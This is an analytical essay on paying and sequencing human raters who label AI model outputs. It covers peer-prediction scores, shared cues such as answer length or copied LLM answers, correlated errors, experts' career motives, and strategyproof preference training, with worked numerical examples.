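With a maximum reward of $100, paying for a single final report can keep the forecaster searching for all ten periods if each period costs her up to about $4.10. Basing pay on when she reports raises that limit to about $4.90. This second scheme offers generous rewards early for evidence against the event and then lowers them. That wouldn't work with a single final report, because a forecaster who found such evidence late would claim to have found it early. With dated reports, she would be too late to collect the early reward.

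The gain is smaller than it looks because the forecaster stops as soon as she finds something. With these probabilities, she reaches the tenth period less than 2% of the time. But Li and Libgober note that even a little more information can be valuable if it is enough to change a decision.

For most rating work, one final answer is probably enough. Looking for a bug in a program is close to the settings where date-dependent pay adds nothing, because a failed test proves there is a bug and a clean run makes the rater only a little more confident that there isn't one. Checking a historical claim against conflicting sources is closer to the noisy case. Even then, the principal could pay only on known-answer items, though she would have to announce the same payment schedule for every item so that raters couldn't tell which ones those were. Raters might also take falling rewards as a sign that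 the principal wants speed, when the purpose is to make them search longer.

### When to ask the same person again

Asking one person repeatedly raises another problem if that person wants a particular outcome. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) is motivated by liver transplants in the United States. Hospitals must update patients' test results on a fixed schedule, every seven days for the sickest and less often for others, and may send extra updates in between. An earlier study found that hospitals promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority, but tend to wait until the deadline to report changes that lower it.

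The model has two periods and no payments. The agent always wants a "yes" from the principal, who wants to say yes only if the facts support it at the end of the second period. The facts may change between periods but are more likely to stay the same. In each period the agent can run a test, which burdens both sides. He can hide the result but can't fake it. Sometimes he learns the facts without running a test.

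If the agent were sure to cooperate, the principal could decide in advance when to ask for tests, regardless of earlier results. But an agent who can test easily may run extra tests she didn't request and show her only the good results. If the agent reports nothing, she can't tell whether the agent has no evidence or is hiding some. Where this is a danger, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez find that she should tend to ask for new evidence after a report that favors the agent, because an agent who has already reported good news has a strong reason to hide a change for the worse.

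This result can apply even to a rater who cares only about pay, because the design of the task can give her a favorite outcome. If reporting a fault means writing an explanation and approving an answer takes one click, a rater on a flat fee would rather approve. By the same logic, the company should ask for evidence more often after approvals, for example by requesting the log of the tests she ran. This works only for tasks that leave such a record, and a rater who picks the better of two stories has nothing similar to show.

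## Paying for agreement, and errors that raters share

When nobody can check which answer is right, the principal can still compare raters' answers. In the simplest form of agreement pay, the principal pairs a rater with another who judged the same item and pays the first rater a bonus if their answers match. Such schemes are called *peer prediction* because a rater's pay depends on how well their report predicts a peer's.

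In the three-rater example, two raters who both work give the same answer with probability 0.68, and a guesser matches a working peer half the time. Working therefore raises the chance of the bonus by 0.18, so the bonus must be at least $0.50 / 0.18, or $2.78. *Learning to Incentivize* gives the general formula for the smallest bonus that makes everyone work:

cost of the work ÷ ((2 × accuracy with work − 1) × (accuracy with work − accuracy without)).

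When the principal knows the truth, a bonus of $1.67 for each right answer is enough to get a rater to do the work, and three answers cost $4.00 on average. Paying for agreement instead raises that average to $5.67, because a careful peer is wrong a fifth of the time.

She can also pay each rater for matching the majority of the others. *Learning to Incentivize* proves that this gets the same effort for less money once there are enough raters. If a tie among the others counts as a match, the bonus in the example falls to $2.10 with five raters and $1.73 with eleven. Although jurors have less reason to work in a larger group, these raters have more, because the majority of the others is more likely to be right.

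### Asking in pairs

Under the three-rater stopping rule, paying for agreement gives the third rater no financial reason to think about the case, even though her answer decides it. The principal asks her only after the first two raters have disagreed, so she matches exactly one of them whatever she says. If the principal compares her with one of them at random, she has an even chance of the bonus whether she works or guesses. If the principal pays for siding with the majority, she always gets the bonus.

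Hiding the raters' positions means all three share this problem. The average gain from working, for a rater who is asked, falls from 0.18 to 0.155, and the bonus rises to $3.22. The principal buys 23% fewer answers than if she asked everyone at once, but her bill falls by less than 5%, to $5.41.

A better arrangement is to ask two raters at a time and compare each only with her partner. If the first pair disagrees, the principal asks a second pair. The first pair's answers cancel out, so the second pair starts with the question still open and has the usual gain of 0.18. If the second pair also disagrees, the principal tosses a coin. The whole procedure is right 89.6% of the time, the same as a three-rater majority, and costs $4.99 on average.

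If she instead keeps asking pairs of raters until one pair agrees, she is right 94.1% of the time and pays $5.56. The bonus stays at $2.78, although raters who care about the decision would need higher stakes under this rule.

Partners must not hear each other's answers. A rater who copies her partner always gets the bonus, without doing any work.

### Subtracting the agreement that comes for free

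Raters can also agree without copying. If the question is whether a model's answer contains a fault, they can all say "no fault" every time. Each then earns $2.78 per item without doing the work, whereas honest raters keep $1.39 after the cost of their work. *Learning to Incentivize* acknowledges this weakness but does not solve it.

When faults are rare, raters can gain from skipping the work without coordinating. Suppose 90% of answers are fine and the other raters all work. They report "no fault" 74% of the time, so a rater who says "no fault" without looking matches a peer 74% of the time. If she works, she matches only 68% of the time, so no bonus for matching, however large, will make her look.

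Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, correct for this by using several items. The principal first checks whether a rater and her peer agree on an item they both judged. Then she takes one other item that only the rater judged and one that only the peer judged, and checks whether those two answers happen to match. The score is

1 if they agree on the shared item (otherwise 0) − 1 if their answers on the two separate items match (otherwise 0).

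Two raters who always say "no fault" score 1 − 1 = 0, and two who flip coins average 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In the three-rater example, honest raters agree on the shared item with probability 0.68 and on separate items with probability 0.5, so they average 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. The principal pays $2.78 times the score, so on average a careful rater earns $0.50 per item, the cost of her work, and a guesser earns nothing.

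A single score can be negative, but bad luck mostly averages out over a batch. With 100 items, a careful rater would have a negative total less than 1% of the time. If the principal rounds negative totals up to zero, lucky guessers keep some money, so she has to raise the multiplier to about $3.29.

The correction also helps when faults are rare, but such work is still expensive. When 90% of answers are fine, honest raters agree 68% of the time on a shared item and 61.5% of the time on separate ones. The average score is the difference, only 0.065, so the multiplier has to be $7.72.

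Dasgupta and Ghosh prove several results for this score. The raters may differ in accuracy, and the principal doesn't have to know how accurate each one is:

- Working and reporting truthfully on every item is an equilibrium.
- No other equilibrium pays raters more. One pays the same, in which everyone does the work and then reports the opposite of what she found, but it is hard to see why raters would choose it.
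- If raters never invert their findings, the only equilibrium with any guessing is the one in which everyone always guesses.
- That equilibrium also disappears if there is some chance, however small, that a rater's peer is a trusted person who always works.

These results assume that raters can't tell items apart before working on them and don't know who their peers are.

The last result also requires a large enough bonus. If everyone else guesses and a trusted rater with 80% accuracy is the peer 5% of the time, working earns 0.05 × 0.18 of the multiplier, so the multiplier would have to be about $56. If the trusted rater is always right, the required multiplier falls to $33.33, the same as when known-answer items make up 5% of the work, because a trusted peer is another way to check answers.

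### The general principle and its assumption about effort

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain why such corrections work. They pay each rater according to the *mutual information* between her reports and a peer's, a measure of how much one set of reports reveals about the other. A rater can't raise this measure by distorting what she found, so with many items she can't gain by doing so, whatever the others do.

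One version compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the reports were unrelated, then adds up the sizes of the differences. For two honest raters in the example, the difference is 0.09 for each of the four possible pairs, so the total is 0.36, twice Dasgupta and Ghosh's score.

Kong and Schoenebeck account for hidden effort by assuming that a rater who doesn't work learns nothing related to what anyone else knows. Guessing then earns zero, and each rater does best to work on either everything or nothing, depending on how many others she expects to work. With a multiplier of $4 on the 0.18 score, she works if at least 69% of her possible peers do. The more burdensome she finds the work, the higher that percentage must be.

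Both papers assume that a rater's evidence takes one of only a few distinct values. In practice, she may be almost sure of one answer or barely lean towards it. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), schemes that elicit truthful reports when raters see a plain yes or no generally stop doing so when the evidence comes in degrees. Raters close to the dividing line between two answers may gain by reporting the other one.

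### Finding the right bonus over time

The principal also has to set the bonus without knowing how accurate her raters are. *Sequential Peer Prediction* infers their accuracy from how often they match. If they err independently and are right with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives

accuracy = ½ + ½ × √(2 × match rate − 1).

A match rate of 0.68 gives an accuracy of 80%. If only half of the raters work at a given bonus, the match rate is 0.545 and the formula gives 65%, which is again the correct average.

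The principal then searches for the best bonus as follows:

1. She divides the raters at random into two groups.
2. She tries a range of bonuses in both groups, paying by Dasgupta and Ghosh's score and recording the match rate at each level.
3. For each group, she picks the bonus with the best balance of accuracy and cost, using only the other group's data.
4. From time to time she goes back and tries the other levels again.

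Because bonuses are set using the other group's data, a rater cannot raise her own bonus by holding back effort. A group could agree to hold out for more money, but any member who finds an item easy enough does better by working on it.

The method learns slowly. Its total loss over T rounds, compared with using the best bonus from the start, grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average loss per round therefore falls at least as fast as about 1/T^(1/4), and halving it can take 16 times as many rounds.

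In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) reduce this to four times as many, but they count only overpayment, with everyone working throughout. At first, an expert supplies the right answers and the principal pays raters a bonus for matching them. She learns from those reports how raters' answers relate to each other, and from then on she pays raters by comparing their answers with their peers'.

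Because her estimates are imperfect, she pays somewhat more than they call for. In Han and colleagues' example, looking at an image costs each of two raters 10 cents, and both are right 90% of the time. The cheapest scheme adds about 16 cents for a match and subtracts the same for a mismatch, so a careful rater earns 10 cents on average, just enough to cover the cost of looking. If the raters are right only 80% of the time, they average less than 6 cents, which doesn't cover that cost, so they have no reason to work. Adding or subtracting $1 instead works for any accuracy above about 66%, but it costs far more. Han and colleagues start with a wide safety margin and narrow it as reports accumulate. They prove that no scheme that reliably keeps raters truthful can make total overpayment grow more slowly, apart from logarithmic factors.

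They tested the method only in simulation. In 1,000 runs of a million items each, lying or guessing would never have paid a rater more than honest work. But the expert had to label roughly the first 100,000 items. At the prices they assumed, that cost about a third as much as all the raters' work. They also assumed that raters think only about the current item and that raters' accuracy doesn't change.

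### A cue that everyone can see

*Sequential Peer Prediction* describes a simple way to beat the corrected score. Suppose raters see the same numbered list and agree to say "fault" on even numbers and "no fault" on odd ones. Their answers always match on a shared item but match only half the time on separate items, so their score is 0.5, the highest possible and almost three times the score for honest work. The principal can prevent this by numbering the items differently for each rater.

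She cannot do the same with a cue in the answers themselves. If all raters choose the longer of two answers, they also score 0.5, without having to talk to each other first. Kong and Schoenebeck's version does no better, because raters who follow a shared cue do no work but still give closely related reports, which the effort model rules out. The mutual information between two honest raters' reports is about 0.1 bits, compared with 1 bit for two raters who follow the same cue.

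Suppose the longer answer is better 60% of the time. A rater who picks it without reading matches a working peer with probability 0.56 and scores 0.06. Honest work scores only 0.12 more, so the multiplier must rise from $2.78 to $4.17 even if all the other raters work. If everyone picks the longer answer without reading, each earns $2.08 per item for no work, compared with the $0.25 each would have kept if all had worked honestly.

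Raising the bonus further doesn't solve the problem, because it also raises what the cue pays. What a rater does best depends on how many of her peers follow the cue:

| | Score against a working peer | Score against a peer who follows the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Following the cue | 0.06 | 0.50 |

With a multiplier of $10, following the cue pays better once one in eight peers follows it. If more than 21% of peers follow it, doing the same pays better no matter how large the bonus is.

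The principal may not notice, because the match rate, her usual measure of quality, improves. In *Sequential Peer Prediction*, a match rate of 100% implies perfect accuracy, so if raters follow the cue at every bonus size, she will conclude that the smallest bonus gets flawless work.

When raters judge taste rather than fact, the cue can be a guess about what other people like. A rater who prefers the plainer of two stories, but expects most others to choose the more dramatic one, earns more by choosing the dramatic one. A company collecting preferences therefore loses the opinions of people who believe they are in the minority. Kong and Schoenebeck name getting honest answers from these people as one of the two main challenges in this field.

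### Raters who paste in a model's answer

Raters can use a language model as a shared cue for almost any question. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, which estimated that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, used language models to summarize texts. That figure is a weak guide to preference raters today. Models have improved a great deal since then, which makes copying more tempting, but clicking a preference takes less effort than writing a summary, which gives raters less reason to copy.

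Copied preferences are also harder to detect, because a choice between two answers contains no text for machine-writing detectors to examine. Asking raters for a written justification, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, doesn't solve this, because a model can write that too.

A good model's answers are a more dangerous cue than length. If the model is right 70% of the time and gives every rater who copies it the same answer, copying pays better than honest work once about 14% of the other raters copy too. If the model is right 80% of the time, as often as a careful rater, copying pays better even when all the other raters work honestly. The company would then pay human prices for labels it could generate for a cent or two each, on Banerjee and colleagues' figures.

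Zhang and colleagues address this by having the principal ask a model the same questions. She then scores raters much as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, but takes the separate items only from those on which the model gave the same answer as on the shared item. Two raters who copy the model agree on the separate items as well as the shared one, so they score zero. Honest raters still score above zero if their work gives them information that the model's answer doesn't.

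The better the model is, the less they can add. For the three-rater example, the multiplier would have to be:

| Accuracy of the model | Honest raters' average score | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.180 | $2.78 |
| 70% | 0.151 | $3.31 |
| 80% | 0.115 | $4.34 |
| 90% | 0.065 | $7.72 |
| 95% | 0.034 | $14.62 |

The table assumes that the principal's model gives exactly the answer that raters would copy. In practice, raters may use a different model or get a different reply from the same one. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters using two sets of subjective labels and five common models. When the principal and the raters sampled from the same model, human answers were still more closely related to each other than the models' answers were. But two samples from a model usually shared something that the principal's sample didn't account for, so a rater who copies can score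 above zero.

That is enough to catch someone who works on some items and copies the rest. In simulations with artificial cheaters, the method was the most robust of those compared on mixed crowds. It is less suited to catching a rater who does the work and then combines her finding with the model's, for example by reporting a fault if either of them found one. Zhang and colleagues think catching every such strategy may take many verified answers.

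### When careful raters make the same mistake

Raters can make the same errors even if they all do the work. A convincing but false citation may fool everyone who checks it against the same website. To see how shared errors affect a vote, suppose that on 30% of items, all raters who work reach the same finding, which is right 80% of the time. On the other items, they err independently, as before.

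| | Independent errors | Common finding on 30% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority | 0.896 | 0.867 |
| Gain from working, all asked at once | 0.096 | 0.067 |
| Value of a right decision needed | $5.21 | $7.44 |
| Gain from working, asked in turn with hidden positions | 0.124 | 0.091 |
| Value of a right decision needed | $4.03 | $5.52 |
| Confidence after two matching answers | 0.941 | 0.887 |

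A rater who cares about the decision has less reason to work, because on items with a common finding, the others already agree and her answer changes nothing. Asking raters in turn still helps, by slightly more than before (35% instead of 29%).

The effect is the opposite for raters paid for agreement. They now agree 77.6% of the time when they work, so a bonus of $1.81 is enough. Agreement pay therefore costs less as the decisions get worse. The bonus for a rater's own right answer stays at $1.67 because her accuracy hasn't changed.

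The principal also stops too soon, and asking more of the same raters hardly helps:

| Matching answers in a row | Confidence if errors are independent | Confidence with a common finding on 30% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 84.0% |

After the third answer, further agreement lowers the principal's confidence. Ten raters who err independently would rarely all agree, so when they do, they have probably all relied on a common finding. A three-to-one vote is better evidence than a unanimous vote of four, because the dissent proves that the item has no common finding. The principal can then be 94% sure of the majority's answer. Real errors are seldom so all-or-nothing, but a stopping rule based only on the size of the lead always ignores whether any rater dissented.

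### Measuring and breaking shared errors

The principal can correct her confidence without knowing why raters agree. She needs their average accuracy, which she can estimate from known-answer items, and the rate at which two raters match. After two matching answers, the chance that they are right is

½ + (2 × accuracy − 1) / (2 × match rate).

If raters are 80% accurate and match 68% of the time, the formula gives a 94.1% chance that an answer they agree on is correct. If they match 77.6% of the time, the chance falls to 88.7%. The formula follows from counting how often both raters are right, both are wrong, or only one is right, so it also holds when agreement is high because some items are easier than others. It requires the known-answer items to resemble the rest. If raters match more often than their accuracy would predict, the principal should treat their agreement as weaker evidence.

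She can then ask a different group of raters. After two matching answers from one group, a third raises her confidence to 90% if it comes from the same group, and to 97% if it comes from a group that shares none of the first group's errors. When she plans to ask at most three people, she needs three groups that share no errors with one another. If two of the three raters share a finding on 30% of items, the majority's accuracy is 86.7%, no better than when all three do.

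These figures depend on the groups being separate. Hiring raters from another country or training them on a different course may remove habits that one group picked up together. It won't help if both groups respond to the same visible cue, such as length, or consult the same language model. The principal can test whether the groups are separate by comparing the match rate within groups with the rate between them.

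When raters can coordinate on a cue that takes little effort to observe, checking them against known answers is more reliable than checking them against each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that peer prediction always has equilibria without effort in this setting. They compare a large set of peer-prediction schemes, supplemented with some trusted evaluations, with a simpler rule that checks a rater against a trusted evaluation with some probability and otherwise pays her regardless of what she reports. The simpler rule gives stronger guarantees and needs fewer trusted evaluations.

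Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. The cue example shows why Gao and colleagues disagree. Suppose everyone chooses the longer answer, which is right 60% of the time, and known-answer items make up 5% of the work. Without agreement pay, a bonus of $50 per scored item is enough to get a rater to start working. If the principal also pays by Dasgupta and Ghosh's score at $4.17, a rater who starts working no longer always matches her peers and loses $1.83 per item in agreement pay. The bonus on scored items then has to be $233, because agreement pay now rewards staying with the cue.

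The principal can lower the $50 by choosing which items to score. If the longer answer is worse in half of the scored items, the length cue is no better than a coin flip on them, and $33.33 is enough. She needs to know which cue raters use, but she can find candidates by checking what their choices have in common.

Known answers also make it possible to reward a rater for being right where others are wrong. Suppose two raters check a claim against the same website, which is right 80% of the time. A third rater could use that website too, or spend an extra $0.20 to consult an independent source that is equally reliable. A plain bonus for right answers gives her no reason to spend the $0.20, and paying for agreement discourages her from doing so. But if she uses the independent source, she will be right while both others are wrong on 16% of all items. An additional bonus of $1.25 on those items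 would cover her extra cost on average. If only 5% of items have known answers, the bonus would have to be $25.

She could try to collect this bonus by contradicting the website, but she would lose far more in ordinary bonuses than she gained. Once the other raters also use different sources, the company rarely has to pay the extra bonus. No experiment with paid raters supports these numbers, so a company would first have to try the bonus on a small scale and check whether raters' errors become less alike.

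## Raters who want something other than a right decision

Bonuses work on raters who want money, but a rater may want other things as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, or that a platform's way of contracting may have selected them. A principal who controls the order of queries can sort private motives by what satisfies them:

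- A rater who wants acceptance is satisfied if the final decision matches her answer, whichever answer that is.
- A rater who wants to be hired is satisfied if the principal picks her for the next job, usually from among those who backed the winning answer.
- A rater who wants to steer the model is satisfied only if a particular answer wins, because she wants the model to behave in a certain way.

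### Wanting one's answer accepted

*Motives and Implementation* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 1998) is about groups of experts, such as referees judging a paper or doctors advising on an operation. The question they face has two equally likely answers, and the group has an odd number of experts, at least three. Each expert has a finding, which takes no effort to get and has the same probability of being right as any other expert's.

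If the raters care only about a right decision, every procedure has an equilibrium that does no better than asking one of them. In the three-rater example, that means 80% accuracy instead of 89.6%. A majority vote has an equilibrium in which everyone says A regardless of what they found. If the raters speak publicly in turn, they may all copy the first one.

The general proof relies on the fact that adding only a second opinion does not make the decision more accurate here. If two raters are each right 80% of the time, a decision based on both is also right 80% of the time, because the principal can only toss a coin when they disagree. In any procedure, we can fix all but one rater's answers so that the remaining rater's answer determines the decision, and she follows her finding. If anyone else also started to use his own finding, the decision would depend on two findings instead of one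 and be no more accurate, so nobody has a reason to change.

Glazer and Rubinstein mention a scheme by Abreu and Matsushima that could help, in which the principal usually follows the majority but occasionally follows one expert picked at random. Even a tiny chance of being picked gives an expert a reason to report a finding she got for free, but it isn't enough to make her do $0.50 of work to get one.

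Now suppose the experts also want their own recommendations accepted. This makes a plain majority vote worse, because someone who breaks ranks will probably end up on the losing side. But Glazer and Rubinstein found a procedure that turns the wish for acceptance to the principal's advantage:

1. The principal makes one expert the controller.
2. Each of the others secretly recommends an answer. At the same time, the controller chooses whose votes will count. He must choose an even number of people, and may choose none.
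3. The principal tells the controller how many of the counted votes went to each answer, but not who cast them.
4. The controller adds his own vote, and the majority decides.

In the only equilibrium, everyone reports truthfully and the controller counts every vote. This holds however much or little the experts care about acceptance, as long as they care somewhat about both acceptance and the decision.

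The controller can always be on the winning side. If the counted votes are tied, his own vote decides, and if they aren't, he can join the majority without affecting the result. He therefore has no reason to count any votes except those that make the decision most accurate. An expert whose vote he leaves out can't influence the decision, so she can only try to match it, and her best chance is to report what she found. But that makes her vote useful, so the controller should have counted it.

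Suppose there are three raters, a controller and two voters, and one voter always says A while the other always says B. The votes always tie, so the controller decides alone and is right 80% of the time. If the first voter started reporting her finding instead, the decision would still be right 80% of the time, so a voter who cared only about the decision would have no reason to switch. But switching would raise her chance of matching the decision from 50% to 84%. A voter who also wants her answer accepted will therefore switch, so the bad equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium.

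Raters' wish for acceptance can't guarantee a right decision on its own. If no rater cares about the decision, every equilibrium has a mirror image in which all the raters treat a finding of A as B and a finding of B as A. The principal then gets the wrong answer whenever she would have got the right one in the original equilibrium.

Costly work also weakens the result. Suppose each of the three raters values a right decision at $2 and acceptance at $2, and the controller can see the count before deciding whether to work. He then works only on ties, where his effort is worth 0.3 × $2 = $0.60. For each voter, working raises the chance of a right decision by 0.096 and the chance of acceptance by 0.18, which is worth about $0.55 in total. This exceeds the $0.50 cost of working, so there is an equilibrium in which everybody works.

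There is also an equilibrium in which the controller counts no one's vote. A voter's work is then worth only 0.18 × $2 = $0.36, so both voters guess, and the controller is right to ignore them. Accuracy returns to 80%. Ruling out this equilibrium would require acceptance to be worth at least $2.78 to each voter.

### Paying raters to match the final decision

Whenever a company pays raters for matching the label it finally adopts, it makes them want their own labels to be adopted. In the three-rater example, a rater who works matches the majority 84% of the time if the other two also work. A given colleague agrees with her 68% of the time, which puts her in the majority, and when that colleague disagrees, the third rater sides with her half the time. If she guesses while the other two work, she matches the majority 66% of the time, so working raises her chance of the bonus by 18 percentage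 points.

If the principal asks two raters first and the third only when they disagree, the third again gets the bonus whatever she says, so a rater who doesn't know her position gains on average

(0.18 + 0.18 + 0.32 × 0) / 2.32 = 0.155.

| How the principal asks | Gain from working | Bonus needed | Average bill | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.18 | $2.78 | $7.00 | 89.6% |
| In turn, positions hidden | 0.155 | $3.22 | $6.44 | 89.6% |
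| In turn, positions known | 0.09 for the first two, none for the third | $5.56 | $11.11 | 80.0% |

When raters know their positions, the third one guesses, which also gives the first two less reason to work. If one of them guesses wrong and the other disagrees, a third rater who works will usually reject the wrong answer, but one who guesses will back it half the time.

A rater who wants the decision to be right has the most reason to work when she is asked third, but that is when a rater who wants acceptance has the least reason to work. If a rater wants both, asking raters one at a time without telling them their positions strengthens her overall reason to work only if she values a right decision at least 0.88 times as much as acceptance.

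The same pay rule could do harm in expert work. Scale AI's *building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* describes a process for PhD-level problems in which an "attempter" and a "reviewer" each solve the problem without seeing the other's answer. If they need to reach a consensus, they then discuss the problem, and another person does a final check. The blind rounds keep the experts' initial answers independent. But if their pay depended on matching the consensus, each would have an incentive to give way quickly in the discussion, regardless of who was right.

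### Wanting to be hired

Experts who hope for future work want to look able. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey, describes a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which two experts speak publicly in turn. Able experts would observe the same thing, while less able ones make independent observations, so agreement is a sign of ability. The second expert may therefore repeat what the first one said instead of reporting what he found. He can't do this if the first expert's answer is hidden from him.

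The consultants in Shen's model want to be hired. The principal has a hunch about the right action before she asks any of them. She hires one for a fixed fee and has him carry out what he recommended.

In one example, a principal has a hunch that is right 70% of the time and a job worth $60,000 to give to one of three consultants, who are each right 60% of the time if they investigate. She should follow her hunch unless all three consultants oppose it. If she asks them one at a time, she can hire the first who supports her hunch. If nobody does, she hires one of the three at random.

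| | All at once | In turn, positions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants asked, on average | 3 | 1.68 |
| Chance of the job after an honest report | 33.3% | 59.5% |
| Chance after reporting the opposite of what he found | 30.0% | 53.6% |
| Chance after a guess | 31.7% | 56.5% |
| Highest cost at which he investigates | $1,000 | $1,786 |

These chances apply to a consultant whom the principal asks, assuming the others investigate and report honestly. The limits are low compared with the fee because a consultant who guesses is nearly as likely to get the job as one who investigates.

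Shen considers a principal who asks consultants in turn, discloses nothing, and hires as soon as the remaining consultants could no longer change the principal's mind. Shen proves that no other procedure that always reaches the best-supported decision can get consultants to do work that takes more effort. Asking all three at once is equivalent to asking them in turn but continuing after the decision is settled. A consultant would then have a 44% chance of being asked when it is too late for him to get the job. Stopping once the decision is settled removes those cases, so everyone the principal asks still has something to gain.

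This is the opposite of what happened with the bonus for matching, because only one consultant can win. Suppose the principal in the three-rater example gave a single prize to a randomly chosen rater on the winning side. If she asked the raters in turn, the third would still have no reason to work, but there would also be fewer people to share the prize with, and the second effect is larger. The prize would have to be $8.33 if the principal asked everyone at once, and $6.44 if she asked in turn with hidden positions. Such a prize works even on a rater who cares only about pay, provided it is worth money to her.

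#### Why a consultant might report the opposite

Shen describes two forces that act on a consultant who has investigated. The *majority effect* favors honesty, because other consultants' findings and the principal's hunch all tend towards the truth, so she is more likely to adopt an honest recommendation. But he may then have to compete for the job with everyone else who made the same recommendation.

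The *minority effect* favors lying. Suppose the principal's hunch is A, and the consultant and both his rivals have found B. If he says B, the principal drops her hunch and he has a one-in-three chance of the job. If he says A, he is her only supporter and gets the job for certain. He can't know he is in this situation, but the chance that he is makes lying more attractive.

When the consultants trust the principal's hunch as much as she does, the majority effect is always stronger, and honest reporting is an equilibrium as long as investigating takes little enough effort. That can change if they think she is overconfident. Suppose they believe her hunch is right only 52% of the time, while she believes it is right 70% of the time and acts on that belief. A consultant's own finding is then almost no help in guessing her hunch, because he expects the two to match 50.4% of the time instead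 of 54%. He also thinks it more likely that all the consultants will disagree with her. If she asks everyone at once, he has a 33.3% chance of getting the job with an honest report and a 33.6% chance with a false one, so he would lie even if investigating took no effort.

Asking consultants one at a time doesn't help. Shen proves that whenever honesty fails in this way when everyone is asked at once, it also fails under every other procedure that aims for the best-supported decision. It also doesn't matter whether the principal really is overconfident, since consultants act on what they believe.

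When there are four or more consultants, suspecting that the principal is overconfident gives them another reason to lie. In one of Shen's examples, consultants are right 70% of the time and the principal thinks her hunch is 90% likely to be right. Suppose a consultant knew that one of his three rivals supported the hunch and two opposed it. The principal would follow her hunch whatever he said, so he would want to guess what it was. If he believed her hunch was right only 60% of the time, the two opposing rivals would convince him that it was probably wrong, and that his own finding probably contradicted it. Recommending the opposite of what he found would then give him a 54% chance of matching the hunch.

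The remedy is to bring in more consultants. In a large group, the principal needs nearly half of them to support her hunch before she can rely on it. A consultant whose answer decides the matter then faces about as many competitors on one side as on the other, and has little to gain from joining the smaller group. Shen proves that honesty always returns once the group is large enough, but Shen's formulas show that adding one or two people may not be sufficient:

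| Consultants available | Supporters needed to uphold the hunch | Least accuracy consultants must credit the hunch with to be honest | Highest cost when they credit it with 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 53.3% | $1,786 |
| 4 | 1 | 55.7% | $1,690 |
| 5 | 2 | no minimum | $1,045 |
| 6 | 2 | 50.5% | $998 |

The last column is for asking consultants in turn with hidden positions. Adding a fourth consultant makes the problem worse, because one supporter is still enough to uphold the hunch and there are more potential competitors on the other side. Adding a fifth solves the problem, but lowers by more than a third the highest cost at which anyone will investigate. A principal who suspects that her consultants don't trust her judgement must therefore choose between honest reports and thorough ones, unless she can raise the fee. If her hunches have a good record, showing it to the consultants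 would be cheaper than raising the fee.

A company that buys labels has a hunch in this sense if it already favors an answer, for instance because its reward model scores that answer higher. If raters think the company trusts the model too much, and the company promotes people whose labels it ends up using, the raters have a reason to guess which answer the model scores higher instead of reporting their own preference.

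### Wanting to steer the model

The raters discussed so far want to side with the winning answer, whichever it is. Others may want the trained model to share their politics, promote a product or flatter its users. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. It cites Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that standard preference training implicitly combines labels by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores an option by how many others it beats. Under that rule, a voter can help her favorite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if she likes the rival.

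Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether any training method can prevent raters from misreporting their preferences. In their model, each of k raters weights several features of an answer, and her satisfaction is the weighted sum. She labels n pairs of answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but labels them as if she had different weights if this leads to a model she likes better. The developer wants the model that gives raters the highest average satisfaction.

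Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. The developer can train a balanced model, which scores ½ on both features, or a terse one, which scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the developer picks the balanced model, because total satisfaction is 1 with it and ¾ with the terse one. But the first rater can label as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity. The weights on warmth then cancel out, and the developer picks the terse model. Her satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, and the other rater's falls from ½ to 0.

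Labels record only which answer a rater picked, so she exaggerates a preference by picking the kind of answer she favors more consistently. If a rater who prefers the warmer of two answers 60% of the time picks it at that rate, the fitted score gap is about 0.4. If she picks it 99% of the time, the gap is about 4.6.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater can destroy nearly all the value of a method that estimates each rater's weights on features separately and then maximizes total value across raters. In their example, everyone except the dishonest rater wants the same thing, and one model provides a lot of it. A second model provides a little of what she wants and a lot of a feature nobody cares about. She pretends to care strongly about that feature, so the developer trains the second model, which gives her almost nothing and the others nothing they want. This works only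 if the others' weights are small enough for her exaggeration to outweigh them combined. If the developer instead pools all labels into one reward model, a rater who supplies 1% of the labels on a topic can change the recorded win rates there by at most one percentage point.

### The price of ruling out manipulation

A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method produces a model k times worse than the best possible one, where k is the number of raters. They derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory. Under that theorem, if at least three options could win, a strategyproof rule without chance must always follow the same person. A strategyproof rule that uses chance can only pick at random among rules that follow one person and rules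 that choose between two fixed options.

Suppose each of ten raters has a different favorite, worth 1 to her, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Each rater gets nothing from any other option. A method that follows one rater picks her favorite, which produces a total of 1 however much data the method collects. The shared second choice would produce 9.9.

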